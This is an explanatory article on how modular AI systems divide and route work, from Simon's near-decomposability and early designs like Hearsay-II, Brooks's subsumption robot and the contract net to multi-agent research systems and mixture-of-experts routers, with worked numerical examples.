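# Modular and Distributed Control in AI Systems: How Delegated Subprocesses Are Organised

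## What a module is and what controlling one involves

Many AI systems consist of parts that each do some of the work. The parts may be small networks inside one language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues). They may also be separate programs that read and write a shared data store, or agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search in a loop until they finish a task. A part is a module if it has its own job and its components interact more with each other than with the rest of the system. Control is the process that determines which module acts, when, and on what input. Writers on AI safety also use "control" to mean human oversight of AI, which is a separate matter.

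Engineers divide systems this way to run only part of a large model at a time, change one part without disturbing the others, or do several things at once. Researchers have to test whether the parts end up with distinct jobs and whether the benefits of the division outweigh its drawbacks, and the results vary considerably between systems.

### One task done two ways

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes giving the same request to a single agent and to a group of agents. The request was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer. In the group, a lead agent split the request into parts and started several subagents, each with its own instructions and tools. The subagents searched at the same time and sent back what they found,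 and the system got the answer right.

A single agent and a group of subagents search in much the same way, but they differ in context, the text available to a language model when it produces its next output. A single agent's context includes its earlier searches (until the context fills up), so it can detect when it is about to repeat one. Each subagent has only its own work in context, so someone has to write down the boundaries between their tasks. When the lead agent in an early version gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

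Anthropic found that the group outperformed the single agent by 90.2% on its internal evaluation. By the company's figures, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both the division of work and the group's much higher token use, and it is hard to say how much comes from each.

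### Near-decomposability

The definition of a module given above comes in substance from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is almost uniform. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of difference. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large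 values of $r_{ij}$ in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is zero or below some small number $\varepsilon$.

Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. After the first few hours, one thermometer reading per room describes the building as well as readings from every cubicle would.

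The long-run property is probably more useful to a designer, because it lets one part deal with another through a summary. A lead agent that reads only a subagent's findings, not the pages behind them, does well to the extent that the task has this property. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's idea to this case, comparing a language model's limited context with the limited human attention and memory that organisations compensate for by breaking problems up. The comparison does not establish which problems break up cleanly. Anthropic judged in 2025 that most coding tasks had fewer truly parallel pieces than research did, and that work in which all agents need the same context was a poor fit for its design.

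Near-decomposability is also a matter of degree. Fewer systems qualify as the required $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, so there is often no sharp boundary between modules.

### The two watchmakers

Simon told a parable to explain why so many complex systems have this form. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

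If the phone rings with probability $p = 0.01$ while either man adds a part, the chance that Tempus makes the 1,000 additions he needs without a call is $0.99^{1000}$, about 43 in a million. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger, and the watch itself), but each takes only ten additions, so his chance of finishing one without a call is $0.99^{10}$, about 0.90. Simon multiplied three ratios: 1/111 for the number of assemblies, 20 for the work lost per interruption (about 100 parts against 5), and roughly 20,000 for the attempts per completed assembly. He concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

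This is too high by a factor of about two, because it charges Hora five parts for every attempt when nine attempts in ten run to the full ten. The exact expected number of additions for an assembly of $n$ parts is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}.$$

With $n = 1000$ for Tempus, and 111 assemblies of $n = 10$ for Hora, the formula gives:

| Chance of a call per part added | Tempus, additions per watch | Hora, additions per watch | Ratio |
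|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | about 2.3 million | about 1,174 | just under 2,000 |

The factor of two hardly matters to the argument, which depends more on how Hora's advantage varies with $p$. With one call per thousand additions, most of that advantage is gone. If the phone never rings, he is the slower of the two, because he has to add each of his 110 subassemblies to something else. Stable parts help when work in progress is easily lost, which seems to be true of long-running agents. Anthropic reports that errors compound over a run and that restarting is expensive, and its engineers save regular checkpoints so that an agent can resume where it failed.

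Another of Simon's examples shows why checking matters. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar searching blindly has to try half of the $100^{10}$ combinations on average, or fifty billion billion. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. The dials are equally separate in both cases, but dividing the search helps only when there is a way to tell that one part is right before the others are.

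### Four design questions

Anyone building a modular system has to decide how to divide the work, what determines which module acts, how the modules exchange information, and how to combine their results. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar list to survey modular neural networks, comparing how they implement modules, select the active ones, aggregate the outputs, and train the whole. It treats these choices as independent, so most methods are one of many possible combinations. The survey has no separate category for exchange between modules, but one is needed for agents and for programs with a shared data store, where parts may influence each other partway through a job.

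Designers can decide in advance how to divide work among modules, for example by giving each language its own module in a translation system. They can also leave the division to training or to a part of the running system, such as Anthropic's lead agent, which divides the work anew for every request.

Pfeiffer and colleagues call the selection of modules routing. A designer who knows which module suits which input can write the routing rule by hand; otherwise the system has to learn it. The rule can be hard, so that only some modules run, or soft, so that all of them run and a score weights each output. Soft rules are easier to train, but they save no computation.

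Anthropic's 2025 design restricts exchange between modules about as much as possible, because subagents report to the lead agent and have no channel to each other. Parts of a neural network exchange numbers instead of text, and the designer controls how many connections run between them.

Finally, a system can take a weighted average of the results, select one output through a competition, or pass all of them to another part to read. The lead agent reads all the subagents' findings and may then decide that it needs another round of subagents.

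### Central, hierarchical and distributed control

Control is centralised when one process decides for all the parts. It is hierarchical when parts that are controlled from above also control parts of their own. In distributed control, no part has authority over the rest, and rules that apply to all of them determine which one acts or whose answer is used.

Anthropic's research system has central control, which creates a bottleneck. In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch to finish before it went on, so a single slow search could hold up everything. The lead agent also could not redirect a subagent that was already running. If subagents could start subagents of their own, control would become hierarchical. A small network in Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) has distributed control, because neither of its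 two modules instructs the other. Each module produces its own answer with a score for every option, and the answer with the highest score becomes the output.

Simon used "hierarchy" for anything that divides into parts within parts, including a diamond, and kept "formal hierarchy" for systems in which each subsystem has a boss. A system can therefore have a nested structure without any hierarchical control.

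### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and a few facts about them are enough for what follows. The model splits its input into tokens and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

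$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{FeedForward}(x).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. The formula leaves out the vectors at other positions, which the attention step also takes as input. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The context is everything the model can take in during one pass, and its length is limited. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to an outside memory because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

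Each layer in an ordinary transformer takes in the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so the model has no obvious place for Simon's insulating walls. Mixture-of-experts models do have an explicit division, because many small feed-forward networks replace the single one in a layer and only a few run for each token.

To find out what a part does, researchers ablate it (remove or disable it) and see what the system can no longer do. One such result is weak evidence, because the impaired task may just be harder than the tasks the system can still do. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing part A impairs one task but not another, and removing part B does the reverse.

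### Three senses of "modular"

People who call a system modular may mean that its parts are structurally separate, with many connections within each part and few between parts. They may also mean that each part is specialised to handle some inputs or operations and not others, or that a part can be used with the rest of the system switched off. A system that is modular in one of these senses is often not modular in another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set stricter conditions for modules of the mind, including that a module cannot use information held elsewhere while it works.

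The two-module network shows this on a small scale. Each module sees an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to return one of the digits if both are odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could learn to read its own digit and tell the other a single bit, odd or even. In a later version of the experiment, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, gave each module 25 neurons and varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules. The standard index of structural modularity is then

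$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which runs from 0 to a maximum of 0.5. They measured specialisation in three ways: by training a probe to read each digit off a module's internal state, by ablating a module, and by checking how far its state changed when only one of the digits did. On all three measures, networks with $Q$ above 0.4 showed only weak specialisation, which rose sharply only near the maximum.

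A $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules, or about 69 out of 625 in each direction. The task needs only one bit to pass between the modules, and 69 connections can carry far more, even though the modules look well separated in the wiring diagram. The modules also had less reason to specialise when the two digits tended to match. The threshold will surely differ outside this toy network, but *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also warns that separate architecture does not guarantee meaningful roles.

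Two functions can also be separable when they share the same neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $a+b$ and another holds $a-b$. Deleting either neuron damages both quantities. But the sum of the two neurons is $2a$, so if we remove only the direction in which they rise and fall together, $a$ disappears and $b$ survives. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they ablated sets of neurons chosen for their selectivity, and 0.08 with the best grouping of neurons a search found. It reached 0.37 when they allowed a rotation of the axes and 0.47 with a more general linear map. Some rise is to be expected because each step gives the search more freedom, but they tested the result by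 ablation on held-out data. The separation is weaker than in a comparison network whose individual neurons did specialise, where the index lay between 0.59 and 0.73.

Functionally separate modules may still duplicate the same skill. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network to do two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs, and then searched for the weights needed for each sum. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% but left accuracy on the second at 100%. By the ablation test these are two specialised modules, but both do addition, each tied to its own inputs, whereas an engineer would have built one adder and used it twice.

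A further requirement is that a module be usable on its own. The experts in a mixture of experts are separate networks that specialise to some degree, often in things like prepositions or punctuation. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject and tested the reduced model on exam questions in that subject. A standard model lost about 10 percentage points with a quarter of its experts left, and about 15 with an eighth. Different tokens in the same text use different experts, so almost any task needs most of them. A model trained to keep each document within a limited pool of experts lost about 1 point with a quarter left and about 3 with an eighth.

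In the system that Anthropic evaluated, by contrast, the subagents all ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and any of them could have answered a question by itself. They differed in their instructions, their tools and what they had read so far, so any specialisation came from how the lead agent divided the task.

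## Early designs: blackboards, layered robots and bidding programs

Before anyone could train a network to choose which module acts, programmers had to write the rule themselves. Three systems from the 1970s and 1980s took different approaches: a speech program used a central scheduler, a robot's wiring settled most conflicts in advance, and processors in a network bid for tasks. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) extended the idea to a whole mind made of simple competing agents, but left much of the rule for choosing among them unspecified.

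### Hearsay-II: a blackboard and a scheduler

A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed Hearsay-II between 1973 and 1976 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The program answered spoken questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Its predecessor, Hearsay-I, had fewer than 100, according to Erman and Lesser in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*.

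Speech recognition involves several kinds of knowledge, all of them unreliable. A listener who is unsure whether one word is "till" or "tell" and whether another is "rings" or "brings" has four phrases to choose from, and each further uncertain word multiplies the number. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a design in which separate programs, called knowledge sources, each handle one kind of evidence. For example, one proposes syllables and another checks grammar.

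The knowledge sources never call each other. They communicate through the blackboard, a shared data store with separate levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry is a hypothesis about part of the recording, with a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Control runs in a cycle:

1. A knowledge source adds a hypothesis to the blackboard or changes one.
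2. A monitoring program detects the change and alerts every knowledge source that has registered for changes of that type.
3. Each of these runs a test. If the test succeeds, it queues an action, together with a description of the hypotheses that triggered it and the change it will probably make.
4. The scheduler calculates a priority for everything in the queue and runs the item with the highest.

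The scheduler uses only these descriptions and has no built-in information about particular knowledge sources, so programmers can add or remove a source without rewriting the scheduler. Control is still centralised because a single process makes the final choice, but the contents of the blackboard determine the options.

### From sound to sentence

Erman and colleagues trace the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through the system. The first knowledge source cut the 2.25 seconds of speech into segments, such as silences and fricatives, and compared each with 98 phone-like labels. The next grouped the segments into rough syllable classes, typically with three to eight competing guesses for each syllable. A third looked up words containing those syllables and put 90 word hypotheses on the blackboard. Of these, "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" were correct and the other 86 were wrong.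 "Any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.

Another knowledge source then joined words that could be adjacent in both the recording and the grammar. This gave four fragments to build on: "are" at the start of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

The program now worked outwards from the fragments, predicting neighbouring words from the grammar and checking each against the sound. The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", and the sound ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, the wrong word, "Reddy", scored highest at 85, while the correct word, "any", scored 65.

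The scheduler turned to the other fragments first, whereas one that always pursued the most promising word would have continued with "are Reddy". Of 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", 24 passed the check, and "Feigenbaum" had the highest rating, 80. The scheduler also takes length into account, so it ranked "Feigenbaum" above "Reddy" even though "Feigenbaum" had the lower rating. The program extended the phrase leftwards to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", and then to "any by Feigenbaum and Feldman". The knowledge source that joins phrases then found that "any" was also the end of "are any", and merged the two into a complete sentence. The program tried alternatives such as "are Reddy cited by" for eleven more steps, found nothing better, and stopped.

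The program recovered both missing words by predicting them from fragments that other modules had written on the blackboard. A one-way chain from sound to words to grammar could not have recovered a word lost at the second stage.

### How well it worked

Hearsay-II was tested on 23 new sentences from one speaker. It misunderstood two of them, or 9%, and a third would have raised that rate to 13%. It got at least one word wrong in 19% of the sentences. DARPA wanted a system that misunderstood fewer than 10% of sentences from many speakers, so Hearsay-II came close to the goal but did not quite meet it.

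Two experiments on the scheduler showed that the choice of which module acts next mattered a good deal, even with the same modules. In the first, the program ran all the triggered actions in rounds, without ordering them by priority. Word errors appeared in 48% of sentences, compared with 29% with the scheduler, and processing took more than twice as long. In the second, working outwards from the best fragments gave an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% for working from left to right.

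Priorities helped only when the ratings behind them were accurate. An earlier version started higher-level work as soon as it had promising guesses about segments and syllables, and this hurt performance. Even at the word level, a correct hypothesis ranked on average between fourth and fifth among about 20 competitors. The final version therefore finished each of the lower levels before starting the next, and became selective only once it had sequences of words.

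HARPY, a less modular program also from Carnegie Mellon, did better on the same task with the same grammar. It compiled nearly all the knowledge in advance into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which every permitted sentence was a path, and used a simple search to look for the path closest to the recording. HARPY got the meaning wrong in 5% of sentences and needed about a third as much computation. Erman and colleagues attribute its accuracy to a wider search, better rules for how adjacent words run together, and more debugging, though only the wider search has much to do with the architecture.

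Modularity probably helped more during development. The first complete set of knowledge sources, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September, a substantially different set was running on the same framework. Once the programmers understood the task well enough to specify one fixed method, they had less reason to accept the overhead of that flexibility. They also found the blackboard poorly suited to work within a single module. Most knowledge sources kept private data in their own formats, and attempts to move that work onto the blackboard either failed or made the program intolerably slow.

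Other researchers adapted the blackboard to planning, image understanding and protein crystallography. It later influenced global workspace theory, an account of consciousness built around a shared store.

### Brooks's layered robot

Most roboticists in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, as Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. The sensing system turned sensor readings into a model of the world, the planner used that model to work out what to do, and the execution system carried out the plan. The robot could not move until every stage had been built, and a change to one stage could force changes in its neighbours.

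Rodney Brooks of MIT divided the robot's control system by behaviour instead. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986), each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The designer builds and debugs the lowest layer, leaves it unchanged, and adds the next on top. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can take over the role of lower ones.

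The layers consist of small modules that send messages along fixed wires. They share no memory. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways:

- It can suppress an input, which means that its own message replaces the normal one for a set time.
- It can inhibit an output, which blocks the module's messages for a set time and puts nothing in their place.

Layer 0 avoids contact with objects. Twelve sonars measure the distance to nearby objects, and one module treats each object as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance. If the total force is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to turn and drive away. Separately, the Collide module stops the robot when something is directly ahead.

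Layer 1 makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, a module picks a new heading. Another module, Avoid, treats this heading as a pull and combines it with the push from the obstacles:

$$\mathbf{F} = \mathbf{h} - \sum_i \frac{k}{r_i^2}\,\mathbf{u}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the desired heading, $r_i$ the distance to object $i$, $\mathbf{u}_i$ a unit vector pointing towards it, and $k$ a constant. Avoid sends the resulting direction to the module that turns the robot, where it suppresses Runaway's command. The robot now bends its path around an obstacle instead of simply fleeing. Runaway continues to operate, and its commands get through again whenever Avoid stops sending.

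Layer 2 makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module inhibits wandering and starts searching for a corridor of free space. A path-planning module then sends headings to Avoid in place of the random ones. Avoid still adjusts these headings to steer around obstacles, so the exploring layer does not need its own method for getting past a person who steps in front of the robot.

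The robot needs no central world model for any of this because each module receives only the readings it uses. Collide detects objects ahead and works the same way whether the robot is exploring or standing still. One module does produce a map of nearby obstacles centred on the robot, and Brooks considered map-making crucial for later layers. But the robot can act without first merging all its sensor readings into one consistent picture.

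### What the robot did, and the trouble with planning

Brooks ran the robot for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room. With only layer 0, it settled in an open space and moved away when people approached, so two people could herd it through a doorway. It hit nothing, although Brooks reported that the people around it took care to move slowly. With layer 2, it reached distant points in the room despite people crossing its path. The stereo vision module for that layer did not exist yet, so Brooks used a sonar-based corridor finder instead. These were demonstrations, and Brooks did not test a conventional robot in the same rooms for comparison.

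If a higher layer fails to produce a message in time, the robot falls back on simpler behaviour. A fault in layer 0, however, would also affect wandering and exploring, because the avoid module depends on the obstacle forces that layer 0 calculates.

Critics objected that the approach becomes hard to extend to tasks that need planning. Brooks listed eight levels of competence, and the higher ones included building maps, reasoning about objects and making plans to change the world. His robot had the first two and part of the third. The wiring suggests why the rest would be difficult. Layer 1 reads a signal from the middle of layer 0 and replaces another on its way to the motors, so layer 0 is not a closed unit. The designer of layer 5 may have to understand how every lower layer works inside, and can no longer change those layers safely. Simon's near-decomposable systems avoid this problem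 because one part can deal with another through a summary.

Suppression also chooses between current commands, whereas a planner has to compare sequences of actions that the robot has not yet taken. In one case Brooks observed, a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, and the robot drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the obstacle. The idle-time module then started a search for another corridor. This usually gets a robot moving again, but none of the modules that Brooks describes records failed goals or looks for a way round through the next room.

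Three-layer designs, named in Gat's title, brought back the planner but did not have it control every movement. In one version from the 1990s, reactive skills control movement from moment to moment, a sequencing layer switches sets of skills on and off, and a planner above them reasons about goals and resources.

### The contract net: allocation by bidding

A scheduler like the one in Hearsay-II must keep track of all the waiting work, which is hard when many processors at different sites share no memory. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, let the processors negotiate instead. A processor with a task to give out is the manager for that task, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. These roles are temporary, and a processor can be the manager for one task while it is a contractor for another.

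An allocation has four stages:

1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions that a bidder must meet, the information that a bid should contain, and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Idle processors that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. **Award.** The manager compares the bids and gives the task to one or more bidders. It need not wait for the deadline if a satisfactory bid arrives early.
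4. **Report.** The contractor does the work and sends back the result, which the manager processes.

Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles over a large area. Managers have computing power but no sensors, so they look for sensor nodes to supply signal data. Managers choose nodes that give them several types of sensor spread over their area, while sensor nodes choose nearby managers because communication is easier over short distances.

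Here is a small invented case of the same kind. A manager needs a type S sensor in each half of its area and a type T sensor somewhere. It announces the task, and three nodes bid:

| Node | Location | Sensors | Distance from manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | west | S | 2 km |
| Q | west | S and T | 5 km |
| R | east | S | 7 km |

R has also received an announcement from a manager 12 km away, but bids here because this manager is closer. This manager awards the task to Q and R, which together cover both halves and include a type T sensor. Choosing P and Q, the two nearest bidders, would have left it with no sensor in the east, and choosing P and R would have left it without a type T sensor. Q and R start sending signal data, and P is free to bid elsewhere.

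If R breaks down, the manager still has the task description and can announce the task again once it detects that R's reports have stopped. P can bid this time, but P is in the west, and a second announcement restores the service only if a spare node is in the right place. Losing the manager would be more serious, since the contractors would have nowhere to send their results until another processor took over.

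Bidding also adds messages. The allocation above took at least eight: one announcement, three bids, two awards and two or more reports. A manager that already has enough information to choose the right nodes can skip the announcement and bids by using what Smith calls a directed contract. An open announcement makes more sense when the manager has no up-to-date information about which processors are free or what they can do.

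One manager awards each task, so control is centralised for a single task but distributed across the network. A contractor that splits its task and announces the pieces becomes a manager in turn, and a temporary hierarchy forms around that job. Smith tested the scheme in a simulator called CNET. The protocol specifies the form of the messages, but for each new problem a programmer still has to decide what makes a task attractive and what makes a bid good. Smith argues that a single priority number is usually not enough, because a task's importance may vary from one processor to another. The scheme also depends on accurate bids, which are easier to produce when a bid lists a contractor's sensors than when it estimates the contractor's skill.

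### Minsky's society of agents

*The Society of Mind* applies this kind of division to a whole mind. Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, proposed that intelligence arises from large numbers of agents, each too simple to be intelligent itself. (If the agents were intelligent, the theory would only have moved the question down a level, which philosophers call the homunculus problem.)

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on other agents to choose a place for the tower, add blocks, and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these depend on still others for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder alone is little more than a switch, but together with all the agents it sets in motion, it forms what he calls an agency, which can build towers.

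The design includes conflict between agents. Builder competes with Wrecker, an agent for knocking towers down, and both belong to an agency for playing with blocks, which in turn competes with others for eating and sleeping. Minsky suggested that a long conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens it against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker remain deadlocked, the playing agency weakens and the child goes to find something to eat, without any agent having to judge the dispute.

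He also proposed a mechanism, cross-exclusion, in which each agent in a group of rivals inhibits the others, so that a small lead can grow until only one remains active. The idea is clear enough to program, but the result depends on numbers that the book does not supply. Take the simplest version, with two agents whose activities settle at

$$a_1 = \max(0,\; s_1 - w a_2), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; s_2 - w a_1),$$

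where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of their inputs and $w$ is the strength of the inhibition. Let $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.9$. If $w$ is below 0.9, both agents stay active and nothing is decided. Between 0.9 and about 1.11, the agent with the stronger input wins. Above that, whichever agent is already active can hold off the other, even if its input is the weaker one. A programmer would have to choose $w$, and probably a different value for each group of rivals.

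The same gap exists elsewhere in the book. It describes the agents that certain tasks might need, ways for them to compete, and a form of memory that reactivates whichever agents were active during an earlier success. It gives no general procedure for creating agents, setting their strengths or learning which ones belong together. Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students did build a robot that stacked blocks, but by Minsky's account it took years and hundreds of small, purpose-written programs. The book therefore does more to show that such a mind is conceivable than that anyone could build one from its description.

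### The four designs compared

| Design | Who decides which part acts | What the parts share | What happens when one part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | A central scheduler, choosing among actions that blackboard changes trigger | All hypotheses on the blackboard | Other knowledge sources can sometimes recover a missed word; without the scheduler, everything stops |
| Subsumption | Fixed wiring, with priority for higher layers | Messages on particular wires | Lower layers continue without higher ones, but the reverse does not hold |
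| Contract net | Manager and bidders, by mutual selection | Announcements, bids, awards and reports | The manager can announce the task again, if a suitable spare exists |
| Society of Mind | Competition between agents at each level | Mostly signals that switch agents on or off | Rival agents may take over; the book gives no procedure precise enough to test |

The award and report stages of the contract net are the easiest to recognise in current systems built from language-model agents. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system assigns tasks and collects results much as Smith's manager does, but without bidding. Bids would add little information there because the subagents all run the same model. They would be more informative in a system whose agents differ in their tools, data or cost.

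Agents that read and write the same files or task list are using a form of blackboard, and they face the old problem that a wrong entry can mislead every agent that reads it. Many developers also use a form of inhibition, putting fixed checks between a model and its tools that can block an action whatever the model outputs. Here a simple rule overrides the more capable part, which is the reverse of Brooks's priority. Designers use Minsky's open competition less often than an orchestrator or a vote to settle disagreements between agents.

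## How a learned router assigns work to experts

*The Society of Mind* gave no procedure for learning which agent should act. Five years later, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented one for small neural networks. The method trains several networks, called experts, alongside a gating network that learns which expert suits each input. Many large language models now use a similar arrangement inside their layers, where engineers usually call the gating network a router.

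### Why the experts have to compete

A single network tends to learn several different subtasks slowly, because the weight changes for one disturb what it has learned about the others. Separate experts avoid this only if each input trains one or a few of them. Whether that happens depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

Earlier designs blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend. If $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ the proportion that the gating network gives to that expert, the loss is

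$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big(d - \sum_i p_i o_i\Big)^2.$$

Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert with the target separately, and averaged the errors:

$$E_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i p_i\,(d - o_i)^2.$$

Suppose the target is 10, expert A outputs 8, expert B outputs 14, and the gating network weights each by 0.5. The blend is 11, which is too high, so training on the blend's loss lowers both outputs, even though A's is already too low. A is trained to cancel B's error, which changes whenever B does. The experts cooperate, and the system tends to use many of them for every input. In *Lecture 15* of a course on neural networks, Hinton uses a diagram of the same situation to explain why averaging is bad for specialisation.

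When each expert is trained on its own error, A's output rises towards the target of 10 and B's falls towards it, whatever the other expert does. The gating network also learns from how the experts compare. A's squared error is 4 and B's is 16, against an average squared error of 10, so training raises A's proportion for similar inputs and lowers B's. A then gets more of the training on those inputs and improves at them, while B's weights are freer to fit other inputs.

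One flaw remains. The size of each correction depends on the size of the error, so B changes twice as fast as A in this example, although A is the better candidate for the job. Jacobs and colleagues therefore used a third loss in their experiments,

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d - o_i)^2},$$

which multiplies each correction by how well that expert fits the target relative to the others. Here the factor is about 0.998 for A and 0.002 for B, so A does nearly all the learning from this input.

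"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested its method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two resonant frequencies of each sound as the input. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and each expert could only separate classes with a straight line. At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise line. Small differences between them then led some to specialise in one pair of vowels and some in the other. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data on average, while ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters needed 2,209 and 2,435. All of them classified 90% of the test sounds correctly, so dividing the work sped up learning but did not improve accuracy.

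In every run, the gating network eventually gave all but two or three experts a proportion of practically zero. This did no harm because a few straight lines can solve the problem, but in a network with hundreds of experts it would waste most of the parameters.

### From a mixture to a sparse layer

The 1991 system has to run every expert on every training input to compare them, so each extra expert adds computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) avoided this by running only the few experts with the highest scores. They placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two layers of a recurrent language model (a type that preceded transformers), and the gating network chose experts separately for each position in the text.

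This let them add parameters while keeping computation per word roughly constant. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 36 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely words. With a training set of 100 billion words, perplexity fell as they added experts, and at 65,536 experts it was 39% lower than that of a standard model with the same computational budget. It rose again at 131,072 experts, which they suggest may be due to too much sparsity. The models with very many experts used two levels of gating, one to choose a group and another to choose experts within it.

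This change did away with the competitive loss of 1991. A sparse layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts, and training measures the error of the whole model's final prediction, much as in the older cooperative designs. Competition comes from the selection step instead, because an expert that does not run receives no correction. By the 1991 argument, training still pushes experts that often run together to cancel each other's errors, so the division of labour will probably not be as clean as in the vowel experiment.

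### One layer, step by step

For each token, a mixture-of-experts layer in a transformer does the following:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per expert. This gives one number per expert, called a logit: $h = Wx$.
2. A softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1: $p_i = e^{h_i} / \sum_j e^{h_j}$.
3. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest values and runs only those.
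4. It multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight $g_i$, adds the results, and adds this sum to the residual stream: $x \leftarrow x + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i E_i(x)$.

Take a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, and a token for which the router produces the logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0:

| Expert | Logit | Probability | Weight on its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
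| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | does not run |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | does not run |

The weights are 0.61 and 0.22 divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Shazeer and colleagues got the same result by discarding the lower logits before applying the softmax. Some designs use 0.61 and 0.22 directly as the weights.

When only one expert runs, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives that expert a weight of 1 whatever the logits are, so training cannot use the prediction error to adjust the router. For this reason, Shazeer and colleagues thought that a layer had to use at least two experts per token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, kept the original probability as the weight and found that one expert was enough. For a given amount of computation, their models did better than ones that used two.

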